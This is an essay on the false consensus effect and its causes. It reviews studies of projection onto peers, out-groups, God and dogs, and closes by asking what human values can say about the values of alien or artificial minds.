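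If biased samples were the main cause of projection, people who spend more time among like-minded contacts online should project more. Bunker and Varnum (2021), in *How strong is the association between social media use and false consensus?*, tested this prediction in 456 students and 345 people recruited online. They measured the truly false consensus effect for personality, political attitudes and social motives such as seeking status or a partner. Heavier social media users showed a stronger effect, but the correlation was only 0.12, so hours of use accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation. Students who guessed the correlation put it at 0.39 on average.

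Bunker and Varnum infer that selective contact is probably not the main cause. However, they measured how many hours people said they spent on social media, and two people who spend the same number of hours can have very different contacts. People who project strongly may also seek out others who agree with them.

An experiment offers better evidence that biased samples can contribute. Luzsa and Mayr (2021), in *False Consensus in the Echo Chamber*, found that people who saw social media news feeds favouring their own opinions perceived more public support for those opinions. According to Zubrod and colleagues, visible "likes" strengthened the effect, while people who were very interested in the topic were more sceptical. A one-sided sample can therefore raise people's estimates of agreement, but this doesn't explain why people project when they have no sample, as was probably true of most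 Stanford students asked to wear a sandwich board, since few would have seen a friend make that choice.

### What comes to mind first

The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A student who would wear the sign can picture someone agreeing to wear it more easily than someone refusing. On this account, people would project their own choices onto others even if their friends were representative of the population.

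Engelmann and Strobel's lottery experiments fit the ease-of-access explanation well, since students stopped projecting once they could plainly see their group's choices. But ease of access cannot be the only cause, because Krueger and Clement's students kept projecting even with 20 other people's answers in front of them.

Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, argue against availability on different grounds. They asked 154 University of Warwick students about their height, weight, happiness and politics, and where they ranked among other students. Participants could win £5 for an accurate answer. Those near the extremes underestimated how unusual they were. When two students' true ranks differed by 10 percentage points, their guesses differed on average by about 7 points for height, 5 for weight and politics, and less than 4 for happiness. The bias appeared even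 for height and weight, which people see in others every day, so Proto and Sgroi conclude that a shortage of available information cannot fully explain it.

This argument is weaker than it looks. People who are unsure of their rank will guess near the middle, which would produce the same pattern without projection. People who have seen thousands of others may also still recall their own height most easily.

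The students' estimates of averages are more informative. Happier students thought the average student was happier, and heavier students thought the average student of their sex was heavier. Taller students did not reliably give higher estimates of average height, although taller men gave higher estimates for the tallest tenth. Projection was weakest for height, the characteristic easiest to observe in others, which is roughly what the availability account predicts.

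Proto and Sgroi also checked whether memorable extremes distorted the estimates. They found one case, in which students placed the most right-wing tenth of their fellow students too far to the right. Students did this whatever their own politics, so memorable extremists cannot explain why people with different views give different estimates.

### Filling in the details

The supermarket story from 1977 leaves out so much that readers had to imagine the man in the suit, the shop and how the film would look. Someone who pictured a friendly man and a flattering film would probably sign the release and expect others to sign. Someone who pictured a pushy salesman would refuse and expect others to refuse. The imagined scene determines both answers, so neither reader needs to infer other people's choices from their own.

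A single word can have the same effect. One question in Study 2 asked whether students often thought about dying, and students had to decide what "often" meant. A student who took it to mean once a month would say that she and many of her peers often thought about dying, while a student who took it to mean daily would say that few people did.

Psychologists call this filling-in construal, and Gilovich tested its role in four studies in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990). In the first, the false consensus effect tended to be larger for questions that left more room for interpretation. Differences between the topics could have explained this result, so the second study compared a general and a specific version of the same question. The general version produced the larger effect. For example, asking whether people enjoy camping leaves them more details to fill in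 than asking whether they would enjoy two nights in a tent in October.

In the third study, people who made different choices had interpreted the options in ways that matched their choices. They might have adopted those interpretations afterwards to justify what they chose. The fourth study addresses this doubt. Gilovich led people to interpret the options in the same way, and they tended to make the same choice.

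Together these studies are strong evidence for construal, because the second and fourth changed the proposed cause and observed the result. They also raise the possibility that endorsers and non-endorsers are partly answering different questions. If one student pictures a friendly request and another a pushy one, each may be right about the request they have in mind. Ross and colleagues accept that this can look like a flaw in questionnaires, but reply that everyday accounts of behaviour are just as vague. Someone who hears that John refused to pay the painter after seeing the paint job must also guess how bad the work was.

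People can't avoid filling in details when they imagine a situation, but they make a mistake when they forget having done so and treat the imagined situation as the one everybody faces. Lee Ross and Andrew Ward used the term naive realism for a general version of this mistake, in which people assume they see the facts as they are and expect others to see them the same way. Someone who thinks this way needs a special explanation when another person disagrees. Epley, Keysar and colleagues, in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), suggest that people often find this explanation in the other person's character, so that a seller blames a buyer's greed and a teacher blames a student's laziness. The Stanford students who refused to wear the sandwich board may have done something similar when they drew strong conclusions about the person who wore it.

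Construal explains projection less well when a question leaves little to interpret. The contestants on *Play the Percentages* projected even though everyone faced the same trivia question, and some of the Bonn students did so even though the lotteries had exact rules.

### The wish to be normal

People may also overestimate agreement because they want it. If most others would do the same, their own choice seems like a sensible response to the situation rather than a sign of something odd in their character. Some psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s described projection as a defence that people use especially after failing or learning something unflattering about themselves.

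Ross and colleagues distinguish several ways this wish could affect an experiment. People might exaggerate how many others agree with them, either to themselves or only to the researcher. They might say in a questionnaire that they would make whichever choice they think is popular, or actually make that choice when the situation is real. Study 4, which used the sandwich board, partly tested the last two possibilities. Students couldn't simply claim the popular answer, because agreeing meant an embarrassing walk and refusing meant disappointing the experimenter. The effect was still about as strong as in the imaginary version.

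According to Zubrod and colleagues, Mullen's 1985 review tested the idea that people project to look good in front of others. If they do, people who declare their own choice before estimating how many others agree should exaggerate agreement more than people who estimate first, because they already have a choice to defend. The review found no support for this prediction. This is evidence against the idea that people project to impress others, but weaker evidence against the idea that they project to reassure themselves, since people can want to feel normal before they have told anyone what they would do.

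To protect their self-esteem, people may also like to think that their faults are common but their virtues rare. Galesic and colleagues report that Suls and Wan proposed this in 1987 to explain false uniqueness, and that later support for it was inconsistent.

A wish to be normal also does not easily explain the Bonn lottery results, since it is hard to see why that wish would depend on how plainly students could see their group's choices. Such a motive may add to projection when a choice is embarrassing, but people also project when no embarrassment is involved.

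### Starting from oneself and stopping too early

Epley and colleagues propose that people estimate another person's view by starting from their own and adjusting it in steps until they reach an estimate that seems plausible for that person. This is a form of anchoring and adjustment, a mental shortcut in which people start from a convenient value and correct it. Because they stop at the near edge of the plausible range, their estimates remain too close to their own view.

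The proposal fits an earlier experiment in which students put on a T-shirt with an embarrassing picture of the singer Vanilla Ice or the musician John Tesh, then guessed how many people in the room could identify the face. They tended to guess too high. Of the 73% who said they had considered another number first, 72% had started with a higher one, as if they had assumed everybody would notice and then adjusted down.

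Epley and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments. In the first, 70 students heard phone messages from a man named Tom. In one, Tom tells a friend that he must see a comedian himself "to believe how hilarious he really is". Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, which made the same words sound sincere or sarcastic. One group judged what Tom meant, while another predicted how the friend, who knew nothing about Tom's evening, would take the message.

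The friend would hear the same recording in either case, so what a student had read about Tom should not have affected the prediction. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to +1 (sarcastic), judgements of Tom's meaning differed by 1.13 between the two stories, and predictions about the friend differed by 0.61. Students corrected for less than half of the influence of their private knowledge. Dawes's defence of projection does not apply here, because the students' knowledge of Tom's evening was not evidence about what the friend would hear.

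If adjustment takes effort, people in a hurry should adjust less. In the second experiment, 96 students made similar predictions, half of them with a three-second limit. Hurried students who knew Tom was being sarcastic expected the listener to detect sarcasm in 66% of messages, compared with 28% when they knew he was sincere. For students told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference that chance could explain. Hurried students also took longer to predict that a listener would disagree with them (1.01 seconds) than agree (0.82 seconds).

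In the third experiment, Epley and colleagues gave 61 students a cup of Coke and a cup of Pepsi, told them which was which, and asked what percentage of people could tell the drinks apart without being told. About four in five of the students thought they could taste the difference. In an earlier test, people who weren't told had identified the drinks correctly only 50% of the time. Students guessed 64.8% when there was no reward, and 54.4% when the most accurate guess would win a $50 gift certificate.

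That result seems to conflict with *Play the Percentages*, where much larger prizes did not stop contestants from projecting. The difference may be that the experimenter had just told the cola tasters what was in each cup, so they could see why their own experience was a poor guide. A reward may help people adjust further once they know they should, but not help them notice a difference they have overlooked.

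The fourth experiment is less convincing. Students listened to a Queen song played backwards and estimated how many others would hear a hidden phrase in it. Epley and colleagues expected students to accept early estimates more readily while nodding than while shaking their heads. The overall pattern matched this prediction but was barely statistically significant, and neither of the two differences behind it was significant on its own.

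The last experiment tested why adjustment falls short. Some of its 78 participants estimated how many readers would find an ambiguous email sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they considered plausible.

| What participants had read about the sender | Range that others considered plausible | Estimate without time pressure | Estimate within three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
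| A bad experience (suggesting sarcasm) | 59–73% | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| A good experience (suggesting sincerity) | 64–78% | 78.1% | 83.1% |

Without time pressure, participants' average estimates fell at the edge of the plausible range nearest their own reading. If people simply gave too much weight to their own view, they would be expected to do the same when setting the range, so their estimates should fall near its middle. The estimates' position at the edge is therefore the most specific evidence that people stop adjusting early. Participants in a hurry stopped before they even reached the range.

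Still, all these experiments are about perception and knowledge. Participants knew what information the other person lacked, such as a label on a cup or a story about Tom, so they could tell that they needed to adjust and in which direction. People get no similar cue that another mind may lack their values, so someone who has never doubted that status is worth having may see no reason to adjust.

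### Using one's own mind as a working model

Anchoring describes what people do with their own view once they have it. According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Robert Gordon defended in the 1990s, people predict what somebody else will do by imagining that they have that person's beliefs and desires. They use their own decision-making to reach a decision from those beliefs and desires, then attribute it to the other person instead of acting on it. The main rival view is that people apply a general theory of how minds work, which they learn in childhood.

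A simulation is accurate if the inputs are right and the two minds make decisions in the same way. It goes wrong if the judge's own beliefs or desires get mixed in with the imagined ones, which Goldman calls a failure of quarantine. For example, a woman who is afraid of flying tries to predict whether her brother will take a job overseas. She considers his salary, his ambition and his love of travel, but her own dread of the flight leads her to predict that he will stay. She was thinking about him throughout, so she may not suspect that her own fear influenced the prediction.

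People tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, found that owners and buyers both overestimated how similar the other side's valuation was to their own. An owner who imagines being a buyer has to set aside the attachment that comes with ownership, and apparently cannot do so completely.

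A failure of quarantine would produce this result, but the result does not prove that people simulate. An owner could equally start from her own price and lower it too little, which is how Epley and colleagues interpret the finding. They regard the two accounts as compatible, since a person might simulate to get a first answer and then correct it using a general theory of how people differ.

In later work on predicting emotions, Van Boven and his colleagues describe such a sequence, in which people first estimate how they would react in the other person's situation and then adjust for how that person differs from them. The first estimate can be wrong, because someone who is calm may misjudge how she would behave if frightened. Knowing exactly how the other person differs from her would not correct that error.

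Simulation theory does less to explain the percentage estimates that most false consensus studies measure. Running one's own decision process predicts what one person will do. Someone estimating how many students would wear a sign must either simulate many different students or assume that one result is typical. Simulation theory alone does not explain why they would assume that.

### A mind unlike any the judge has met

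None of these experiments involved an unfamiliar kind of mind, so we can only infer which of the causes would still apply when people judge one. A biased sample of such minds can't be a cause, because people have no sample of them. They might instead rely on the minds they do know, but nearly all of these are human. Everyone could then make the same error, and comparing endorsers with non-endorsers would not reveal it.

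The wish to be normal probably also matters less with very different creatures, because their agreement may not make a choice look ordinary the way agreement from peers does. Their agreement could matter more for moral convictions, which people may want every intelligent being to share.

Construal should still operate when people judge an unfamiliar mind, perhaps more strongly. Gilovich found larger false consensus effects when a question left more to the imagination, and people have to imagine almost everything about an unfamiliar mind's situation. The judge's own reaction would also still come to mind first, with no remembered examples to compete with it.

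Anchoring can also contribute, and ignorance may make it worse. If people stop at the first plausible estimate, they will stop sooner when they know less about the other mind, because more estimates will seem plausible. Scientific American's *Winnie the Pooh and the Pervasiveness of Egocentric Bias* illustrates this with A. A. Milne's story about trapping a Heffalump. Pooh and Piglet sincerely want to work out what Heffalumps like to eat. Pooh favours honey and Piglet favours acorns, and neither knows enough about Heffalumps to rule out his own favourite food.

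A person simulating an unknown mind would have to rely mostly on her own values, since she has little else to go on. Even if she knew the other mind's values, her prediction could be wrong if that mind does not turn values into decisions the way a human does.

Epley and colleagues expect people to stop using their own view as a starting point when it seems clearly irrelevant. They suggest that loggers predicting what environmentalists think may rely on a stereotype of environmentalists instead. Whether people do the same with an unfamiliar mind depends on whether they notice that it is different and have a stereotype to use.

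## Do people project less onto minds unlike their own?

People usually project less onto other humans who differ from them. Robbins and Krueger (2005), in *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, pooled earlier studies and found that people project more strongly onto groups they belong to (in-groups) than onto other groups (out-groups). A nurse who enjoys night shifts will probably think that many nurses enjoy them, but she will rely less on her own taste when guessing about firefighters. There is little support for the idea that people expect an out-group to be their opposite.

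Single studies can exaggerate how much less people project onto out-groups than onto in-groups. Riketta (2008) lists several, including Krueger and Zeiger (1993), that found projection onto in-groups but no significant projection onto out-groups. A small study can easily miss a weak effect, so these results don't rule out some projection onto out-groups.

### How much less would be right?

Dawes's calculation gives the justified gap only for a judge's own group, but a correlation can extend it to another group. Suppose women estimate how many men agree with various personality statements. Let ρ be the correlation, across those statements, between the percentage of women who agree and the percentage of men who agree. If the two percentages vary equally widely and are linearly related, the justified gap for men is ρ times the justified gap for women. If two women start from a uniform prior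 and answer a statement differently, their estimates for women should differ by 33 points. Their estimates for men should differ by 30 points if ρ is 0.9, by 17 if it is 0.5, and not at all if it is zero.

People who project less onto an out-group are right to do so only if the two groups' answers differ. On questions where men and women mostly agree, a woman who ignores her own answer when judging men is ignoring evidence that is almost as informative about men as it is about women. To know how far to project, she needs at least a rough idea of ρ, which she can get only from some experience of both groups.

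### Similarity and stereotypes

In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed that when people guess what someone else thinks, they project their own views if the person seems similar to them, and otherwise rely more on stereotypes, which are general beliefs about the members of a group. On this account, a keen hiker guessing whether a banker would enjoy a camping trip will consult her own love of camping if the banker seems similar to her, and rely more on her beliefs about bankers if he does not.

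Ames tested the idea in three studies, both measuring how similar people already felt to a target and creating impressions of similarity. People who felt more similar to a target projected more and stereotyped less, for out-groups as well as in-groups. Jones (2004), in *False consensus in social context*, similarly found that how distant people felt from a group helped to explain why the false consensus effect is larger for in-groups.

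Four attempts to repeat Ames's studies consistently found that people projected whether or not the target seemed similar to them. The finding that people project less onto out-groups is therefore better established than his explanation of it.

If Ames is right, people may still project onto the wrong targets, because they can feel similar to someone who shares their accent, style of dress or taste in music, and these are poor guides to whether two people agree on the death penalty. The impression of similarity can also change while the target stays the same. Ames, Mor and Toma put people in a frame of mind to look for either similarities or differences. When people were thinking about themselves, looking for differences made them project less and stereotype more. When they were thinking about the target's group, it had the reverse effect, presumably because it set the individual apart from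 the group.

People can also misjudge others by projecting too little. *Mind-reading in strategic interaction* applies Ames's account to negotiations and arms races, including Americans' perceptions of Chinese attitudes. In an arms race, the leaders of two rival countries might both prefer to disarm together while each believes the other wants an advantage. Each would then understand the other better by assuming that they shared the same preference. Replacing projection with a stereotype improves a judgement only if the stereotype is more accurate, and Hoch's participants often did worse when they neglected their own attitudes.

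### Gods, who cannot answer a survey

Most believers regard God as far less like themselves than any human out-group is. Yet according to Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2018), children take a long time to grasp how God's mind is supposed to differ from a human one, and even adults often go back to thinking of it as human-like. *The faces of God in America* cites the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked as early as the sixth century BC that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses.

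In *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*, Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) tested whether people also attribute their own opinions to God. In the first four of the seven studies, people rated their own positions on issues such as abortion, same-sex marriage, the death penalty and the Iraq War, then estimated the positions of God and of various people, including the average American, Bill Gates and George Bush. The participants included commuters at a Boston railway station, undergraduates and, according to Yong (2009) in *Creating God in one's own image*, 1,000 adults from a nationally representative database.

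In every sample, people's own positions correlated more strongly with the positions they attributed to God than with those they attributed to other people. If people simply projected less onto targets less like themselves, as research on out-groups might suggest, the correlation would have been weaker for God.

The correlations alone do not show that people project onto God. A Christian who learned in church that abortion is wrong would give the same answer for herself and for God without projecting. Epley and colleagues asked people for their own views first and then presented God and the other targets in random order, so answers about God could not influence people's own answers during the survey. But religious teaching could have shaped those answers years earlier.

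The fifth and sixth studies are better evidence, because the researchers changed people's own views and then checked whether their estimates of God's views changed too. In one of them, about 145 people read arguments about affirmative action. Some read a strong argument in favour and a weak one against. Others read a strong argument against and a weak argument in favour, that the celebrities Britney and Paris supported it. People who read the strong argument in favour became more supportive and were also more likely to think that God was in favour.

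People might have inferred God's view directly from a strong argument, since they might expect God to find it convincing too. The other experiment largely avoids this problem because participants wrote the arguments themselves. The researchers asked 59 people to write and deliver a speech on the death penalty, either for their own side or against it. Giving the speech moved people's attitudes towards the position they had argued. Their estimates of God's attitude moved the same way, but their estimates of other people's attitudes did not.

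These experiments show that a person's own opinion can influence what she thinks God believes, but they don't show that the influence runs only in that direction. In *Believers' inferences about God's beliefs are uniquely egocentric*, Epley and colleagues accepted that a believer who is unsure of her own view may take guidance from what she presumes God thinks.

In the last study, 17 people had their brains scanned while considering their own views, God's and the average American's on issues such as euthanasia and stem cell research. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is more active when people think about themselves, was similarly active when they considered God's views and their own, but less active when they considered the average American's. The result fits the other six studies but adds little to them, because the sample was small and researchers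 cannot tell from similar brain activity whether people derived God's view from their own or their own view from what they believe God wants.

### When it is logical to agree with God

A believer's answers for herself and for God may also match for a reason other than bias. If she is sure that God knows every moral truth and that the death penalty is wrong, she must conclude that God thinks it wrong. If a speech changes her mind about the death penalty, she must also change her answer about God. She can't draw the same conclusion about the average American, who may be mistaken.

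The stronger correlation for God may therefore come partly from what believers think God is, rather than from a stronger habit of projecting. Even so, God's presumed opinion is a poor check on a believer's own. If she infers God's view from her own and then cites it as support, she has counted one opinion twice. Epley compared God's presumed views to a compass that points whichever way its owner is already facing.

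Believers follow this logic only partly, as Lee Ross found 35 years after he and his colleagues named the false consensus effect. In *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012) asked 474 American Christians to place themselves and a Jesus living today on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative). They divided the participants into a more liberal and a more conservative half.

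| Position on the scale | Liberal Christians | Conservative Christians | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 20.8 | 77.1 | 56.3 |
| Jesus's, in their opinion | 27.0 | 72.8 | 45.8 |

The two groups' placements of Jesus were about four-fifths as far apart as their own positions. The correlation between a person's own position and the one they gave Jesus was 0.70 overall, 0.76 among people who identified strongly as Christian, and 0.55 among the rest. The correlation may be higher among committed Christians because they have more reason to want Jesus on their side, or because they took more of their politics from their faith.

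On particular issues, participants thought Jesus would disagree with them somewhat. Conservatives thought he would be more willing than they were to tax the rich to benefit the poor and to ease the lives of illegal immigrants. Liberals thought he would be stricter than they were on abortion and same-sex marriage. So familiar religious teaching limits how far believers project, but only weakly. Liberals' and conservatives' own views on taxing the rich differed by 44.8 points, and the views they attributed to Jesus differed by 42.6.

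Participants also thought Jesus would take a stronger position than they did on the issues their own side cares about most. Liberals thought he would be more generous to immigrants than they were, and conservatives thought he would be stricter about abortion. Ross and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that Christians idealise Jesus and know that they fall short of their own ideals. The survey supports the correlations that Epley and colleagues found, but it did not repeat their comparison between God and other people or their experiments that changed people's views.

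### A god more generous than the believer

Nearly all the participants in the 2009 studies were American Christians, as Yong notes. Research on other believers has instead focused on whether they think God shares their preference for their own group. In *Thinking from God's perspective decreases biased valuation* (2016), the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and his colleagues gave 555 young Muslim Palestinians variants of the trolley dilemma, in which saving several people requires sacrificing one. Participants valued Jewish Israeli and Palestinian lives more equally when they answered from Allah's perspective than from their own.

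Later researchers found the same pattern in other religious groups. *Religious believers think God values the lives of out-group members more*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes studies in which people who favoured their own group thought that God would favour it less. *Thinking About God Discourages Dehumanization of Religious Outgroups*, by Smith, Pasek and colleagues, reports seven studies with 2,323 people in total, six with American Christians and one with Israeli Jews. In six of the seven, participants rated how human they considered various groups and how human they thought God would consider them. The researchers concluded that thinking about God discourages people from seeing outsiders as less than human. *In their God we trust* (2025) cites seven papers on how believers think God wants them to treat outsiders.

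These results show that believers do not simply copy their own answers onto God, but believers could still be projecting strongly. Imagine three believers who value an outsider's life at 20, 50 and 80 on a scale of 100 and think God values it at 50, 70 and 90, respectively. All three think God is more generous than they are, but the one who values outsiders least also gives God the least generous view, and the two sets of answers are perfectly correlated. To learn whether believers project in these dilemmas, researchers would have to compare the answers that more and less generous believers give for God, because the average difference between believers' own answers and those they give for God cannot show this.

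### Reading human feelings into animals

An animal can't fill in a questionnaire, but researchers can test whether people interpret its behaviour correctly. People who misread an animal are often anthropomorphising, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to it. Studies of this mistake compare what people think an animal feels or knows with what its behaviour supports. They rarely compare people who hold a view with people who don't, because everyone who makes the mistake is human.

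In 2007 Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphise. The first factor is knowledge. People know more about humans, and about themselves in particular, than about any other kind of agent. That knowledge comes to mind first, and people correct it only if they have better knowledge of the agent they are judging. The other two factors are motives. People anthropomorphise more when they need to explain or predict what something will do, and when they lack human company.

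The theory can explain why people do not always project less as the target becomes stranger. A diver who has studied octopuses can use that knowledge instead of the human model, while a tourist seeing one for the first time has no such knowledge. If the octopus behaves unpredictably, the tourist may want an explanation more, and the easiest one available is in human terms.

### The dog that looks guilty

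Dog owners often say they can tell when a dog has misbehaved because it looks guilty, and some say it looks guilty before they have discovered what it did. Scientific American's *The Guilty Looking Companion* describes how such dogs may look away, freeze, crouch or hide under the bed. Animal behaviour researchers classify these as signs of submission or fear, which wolves and dogs use to reduce conflict. An owner who sees guilt in them is making the much larger claim that the dog has judged its own conduct by a rule.

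In 2009, Alexandra Horowitz tested whether a dog's "guilty look" shows that it knows it has misbehaved. Owners forbade their dogs to take a piece of food and left the room. Some dogs then ate it, while in other cases the experimenter removed it. When the owners came back, some scolded their dog and others greeted it warmly. Dogs looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the food. The look was strongest in dogs that had eaten nothing but were scolded anyway. Horowitz concluded that the look is best understood as a fearful response to being scolded.

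Her result leaves open whether dogs that have misbehaved also look guilty before anyone scolds them. In a follow-up, Julie Hecht and her colleagues (2012) asked owners to judge from their dog's greeting whether it had eaten the forbidden food. The owners did better than chance, but each had seen how their dog behaved in an earlier trial and could have guessed that a dog that stole food once would steal it again. The owners most likely to have relied on the greeting itself did no better than chance. Hecht concludes that a guilty look alone does not mean that the dog knows it did something wrong.

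In *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action*, Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015) removed this complication by deciding at random which dogs could eat the food. They tested 96 dogs and their owners in Croatia. For half of the dogs, the experimenter put a piece of food back in view before the owner returned, in case the sight of missing food made dogs look guilty. The owner watched the dog for ten seconds without speaking to it or touching it, then said whether it had eaten the food.

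| Did the dog eat the food? | Was food in view when the owner returned? | Owners who said the dog had eaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15 of 24 |
| Yes | No | 11 of 24 |
| No | Yes | 11 of 24 |
| No | No | 15 of 24 |

Of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten the food, 26 said their dogs had eaten it. So did 26 of the 48 owners whose dogs had not. Half of the 96 owners were therefore right, as expected by chance. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so owners might have a slight ability to tell that the experiment missed, but it would be far weaker than many of them confidently claim.

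Ostojić and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their experiment. The experimenter stayed with the dog and, if the dog hesitated, touched the food or tapped the floor beside it. Some dogs may have taken this as permission, or forgotten the owner's command while a stranger was in the room, and would then have had no misdeed to feel guilty about. The researchers suggest repeating the test with an automatic device in place of the experimenter.

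These experiments test whether owners can tell from a certain look what their dog did. They don't show that dogs never feel guilt, because a dog could feel guilt without showing it in a way its owner can read.

### The opposite mistake

The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that people anxious to avoid anthropomorphism can make the reverse error. He called it anthropodenial, the refusal to recognise human-like characteristics in other animals or animal-like characteristics in humans. When a tickled chimpanzee makes a panting sound, for example, a cautious observer may decline to call it laughter. De Waal objected that the cautious description also rests on an assumption about the animal's mind, which can be just as wrong.

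The dispute is partly about which explanation counts as simpler. Psychologists have traditionally preferred to explain an animal's behaviour by the least sophisticated mental process that could produce it. De Waal replied that when two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar processes produce the behaviour. The alternative is that evolution produced the same behaviour twice by different means.

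His argument is strongest for chimpanzees and other apes, which share a recent ancestor with humans, and weaker for much more distant relatives such as dogs. Even for apes, it is a reason to take a similarity seriously but not to assume it, because a related species can use a familiar-looking expression for another purpose. The dog experiments show how to test whether an apparent similarity is real. Horowitz separated the misdeed from the scolding, which normally occur together, and saw which of them the look followed. The same method could support a human-like interpretation if the evidence went the other way.

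### When distance reduces projection

People project less onto a mind unlike their own when they notice the difference and have other evidence about its views. An American guessing George Bush's opinions could use his party and his speeches. Believers have scripture and clergy as evidence of God's views, but as Yong observes, denominations disagree so much about God's attitudes that these sources are inconsistent at best.

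A lack of information cannot be the whole explanation. Epley and colleagues included Bill Gates because most people did not know his views, yet the views participants attributed to God were still closer to their own than those they attributed to Gates. Participants may have relied on a stereotype of rich businessmen to guess Gates's views. They may also have seen no reason to assume Gates was right, whereas most believers assume that God is.

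Long experience does not reliably help either, and dog owners probably have more of it with their dogs than most people have with any out-group. When an owner comes home to a chewed shoe, she usually gets angry and sees the dog cower within a few seconds. She would expect the same sequence whether the dog felt guilty or was afraid of her. She can live with the dog for ten years without seeing evidence of which explanation is correct, unless she happens to scold it for something it did not do and later finds out.

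Simply believing that another mind is very different may do little to change how people judge its views. The students who heard Tom's phone messages knew which way to correct their first guess. A believer who thinks God is infinitely wiser than she is doesn't know which way to correct hers, because she can't infer from God's wisdom whether God would support or oppose the death penalty. She can sincerely believe that God is very different from her and still assume that God shares her view.

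## What can human values tell us about the values of an alien mind?

Nobody can directly observe another person's mind, so even the belief that other people have minds needs justification. The traditional justification is the argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill formulated in the nineteenth century. A woman who burns her hand feels pain and cries out. When she sees a man burn his hand and cry out, she concludes that he feels pain too, because he resembles her in body and behaviour.

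The usual objection to inferring other minds from one's own is that it generalises from one case. Philosophers mostly associate this objection with Norman Malcolm's 1958 work. John Dupré, quoted by the philosopher Bryan Benham, thought an inference from one case to billions was "hardly deserving of the title 'argument'". Duncan Pritchard adds that the one case is apparently unrepresentative. Philosophers have offered other answers to the problem of other minds, but none can claim majority support, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*.

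Dawes answered a similar complaint by saying that one case is still evidence, though weak. This does little to justify the woman's confidence that the man is in pain, since weak evidence might support a probability of two-thirds, and she is practically certain.

Yet one case sometimes justifies near-certainty. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of a new compound can predict the melting point of the next, because she already knows that pure samples of the same compound melt at the same temperature. In Dawes's formula, *n* is close to zero for someone who is confident that a group is nearly unanimous but has no idea which way. If *n* is 0.1, that person's own answer raises their estimate from 50% to 95%.

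Humans are more like samples of one compound than Dupré's objection allows. LessWrong's *Mind design space* points out that a complete stranger will almost certainly have emotions such as anger and sadness, the standard senses and a language, because the same evolutionary pressures shaped everyone's ancestors. People's values vary more than these traits do, but they also have a common starting point, which a mind with a different origin may not share.

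### Eight billion people as one observation

Suppose that nearly everyone on Earth values loyalty to friends. Humans inherited much the same social emotions from the same ancestors, so their agreement does not provide eight billion independent pieces of evidence that an alien would value loyalty too.

Survey researchers face a similar problem when they question people in clusters. A thousand residents of one fishing village can tell them a lot about how often the village eats fish but little about how often the country does. If *r* is the correlation between the answers of two people from the same village, then *m* villagers provide about as much information about the country as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) people chosen at random from it. As *m* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*. With an *r* of 0.5, the thousand villagers are equivalent to about two random people, and eight billion villagers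 would also be equivalent to about two. With an *r* of 0.9, the thousand are equivalent to about 1.1.

For a value that humans share because of their common ancestry, *r* is close to 1, so all of humanity counts as roughly one observation about how kinds of mind differ. Other animals add a little evidence, particularly distant relatives such as octopuses, but they also share ancestors and a planet with humans. Biology as a whole has the same difficulty, which a NASA volume calls a "sample-of-one straightjacket".

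A single observation is still some evidence, as this purely illustrative calculation shows. Let *q* be the chance that another mind's values come from the same source as ours, such as natural selection acting on a social species. If they do, humanity, which values loyalty, is like the first blue chip drawn from an urn of such minds. With no further knowledge, the chance that another mind from that urn values loyalty is two-thirds. Let *b* be the chance that the mind values loyalty if its values come from somewhere else. The overall estimate is then *q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

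| Chance of a shared source (*q*) | Estimate if *b* is 5% | Estimate if *b* is 30% | Estimate if *b* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60.5% | 63.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.5 | 35.8% | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| 0.1 | 11.2% | 33.7% | 51.7% |

When a shared source is likely, *b* hardly matters. Raising *b* from 5% to 50% adds less than 5 points in the top row but about 40 in the bottom row. When a person judges a mind with a very different origin, her answer therefore depends mostly on *b*, and her own values are no evidence about *b*.

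To estimate *q*, she has to consider how the other mind came about. An exact copy of a human brain is an easy case. It belongs to the human cluster, so she could even replace the two-thirds with the percentage of humans who hold the value. For an alien, the answer depends on how broadly she defines the source, and no rule determines the right definition. "Natural selection" probably covers any alien that evolved, but humans may be a poor guide to everything natural selection can produce. If she narrows the source to "natural selection acting on social animals that raise helpless young", humans are a better guide, but the definition covers fewer aliens.

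The two-thirds figure also assumes that humanity is a random draw from intelligent species, which for some values it clearly isn't. Only a fairly curious species would ask what aliens value, so any species asking would be curious even if curiosity were rare among intelligent species. Human curiosity is therefore weak evidence of how common curiosity is.

Nobody has a sample of minds with other origins in which to count the loyal ones, so *b* has to come from a theory of what such minds would value. If people instead set *b* by how natural loyalty feels to them, they are projecting again, even if the formula makes their estimate look rigorous.

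### The space of possible minds

One argument for a low *b* is that minds can take a great many forms. *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (Sloman, 1984) proposed that researchers map the variety of possible minds instead of looking for one line between things with minds and things without. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) says such a map would have to include Earth's animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI system that anyone might build. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many.

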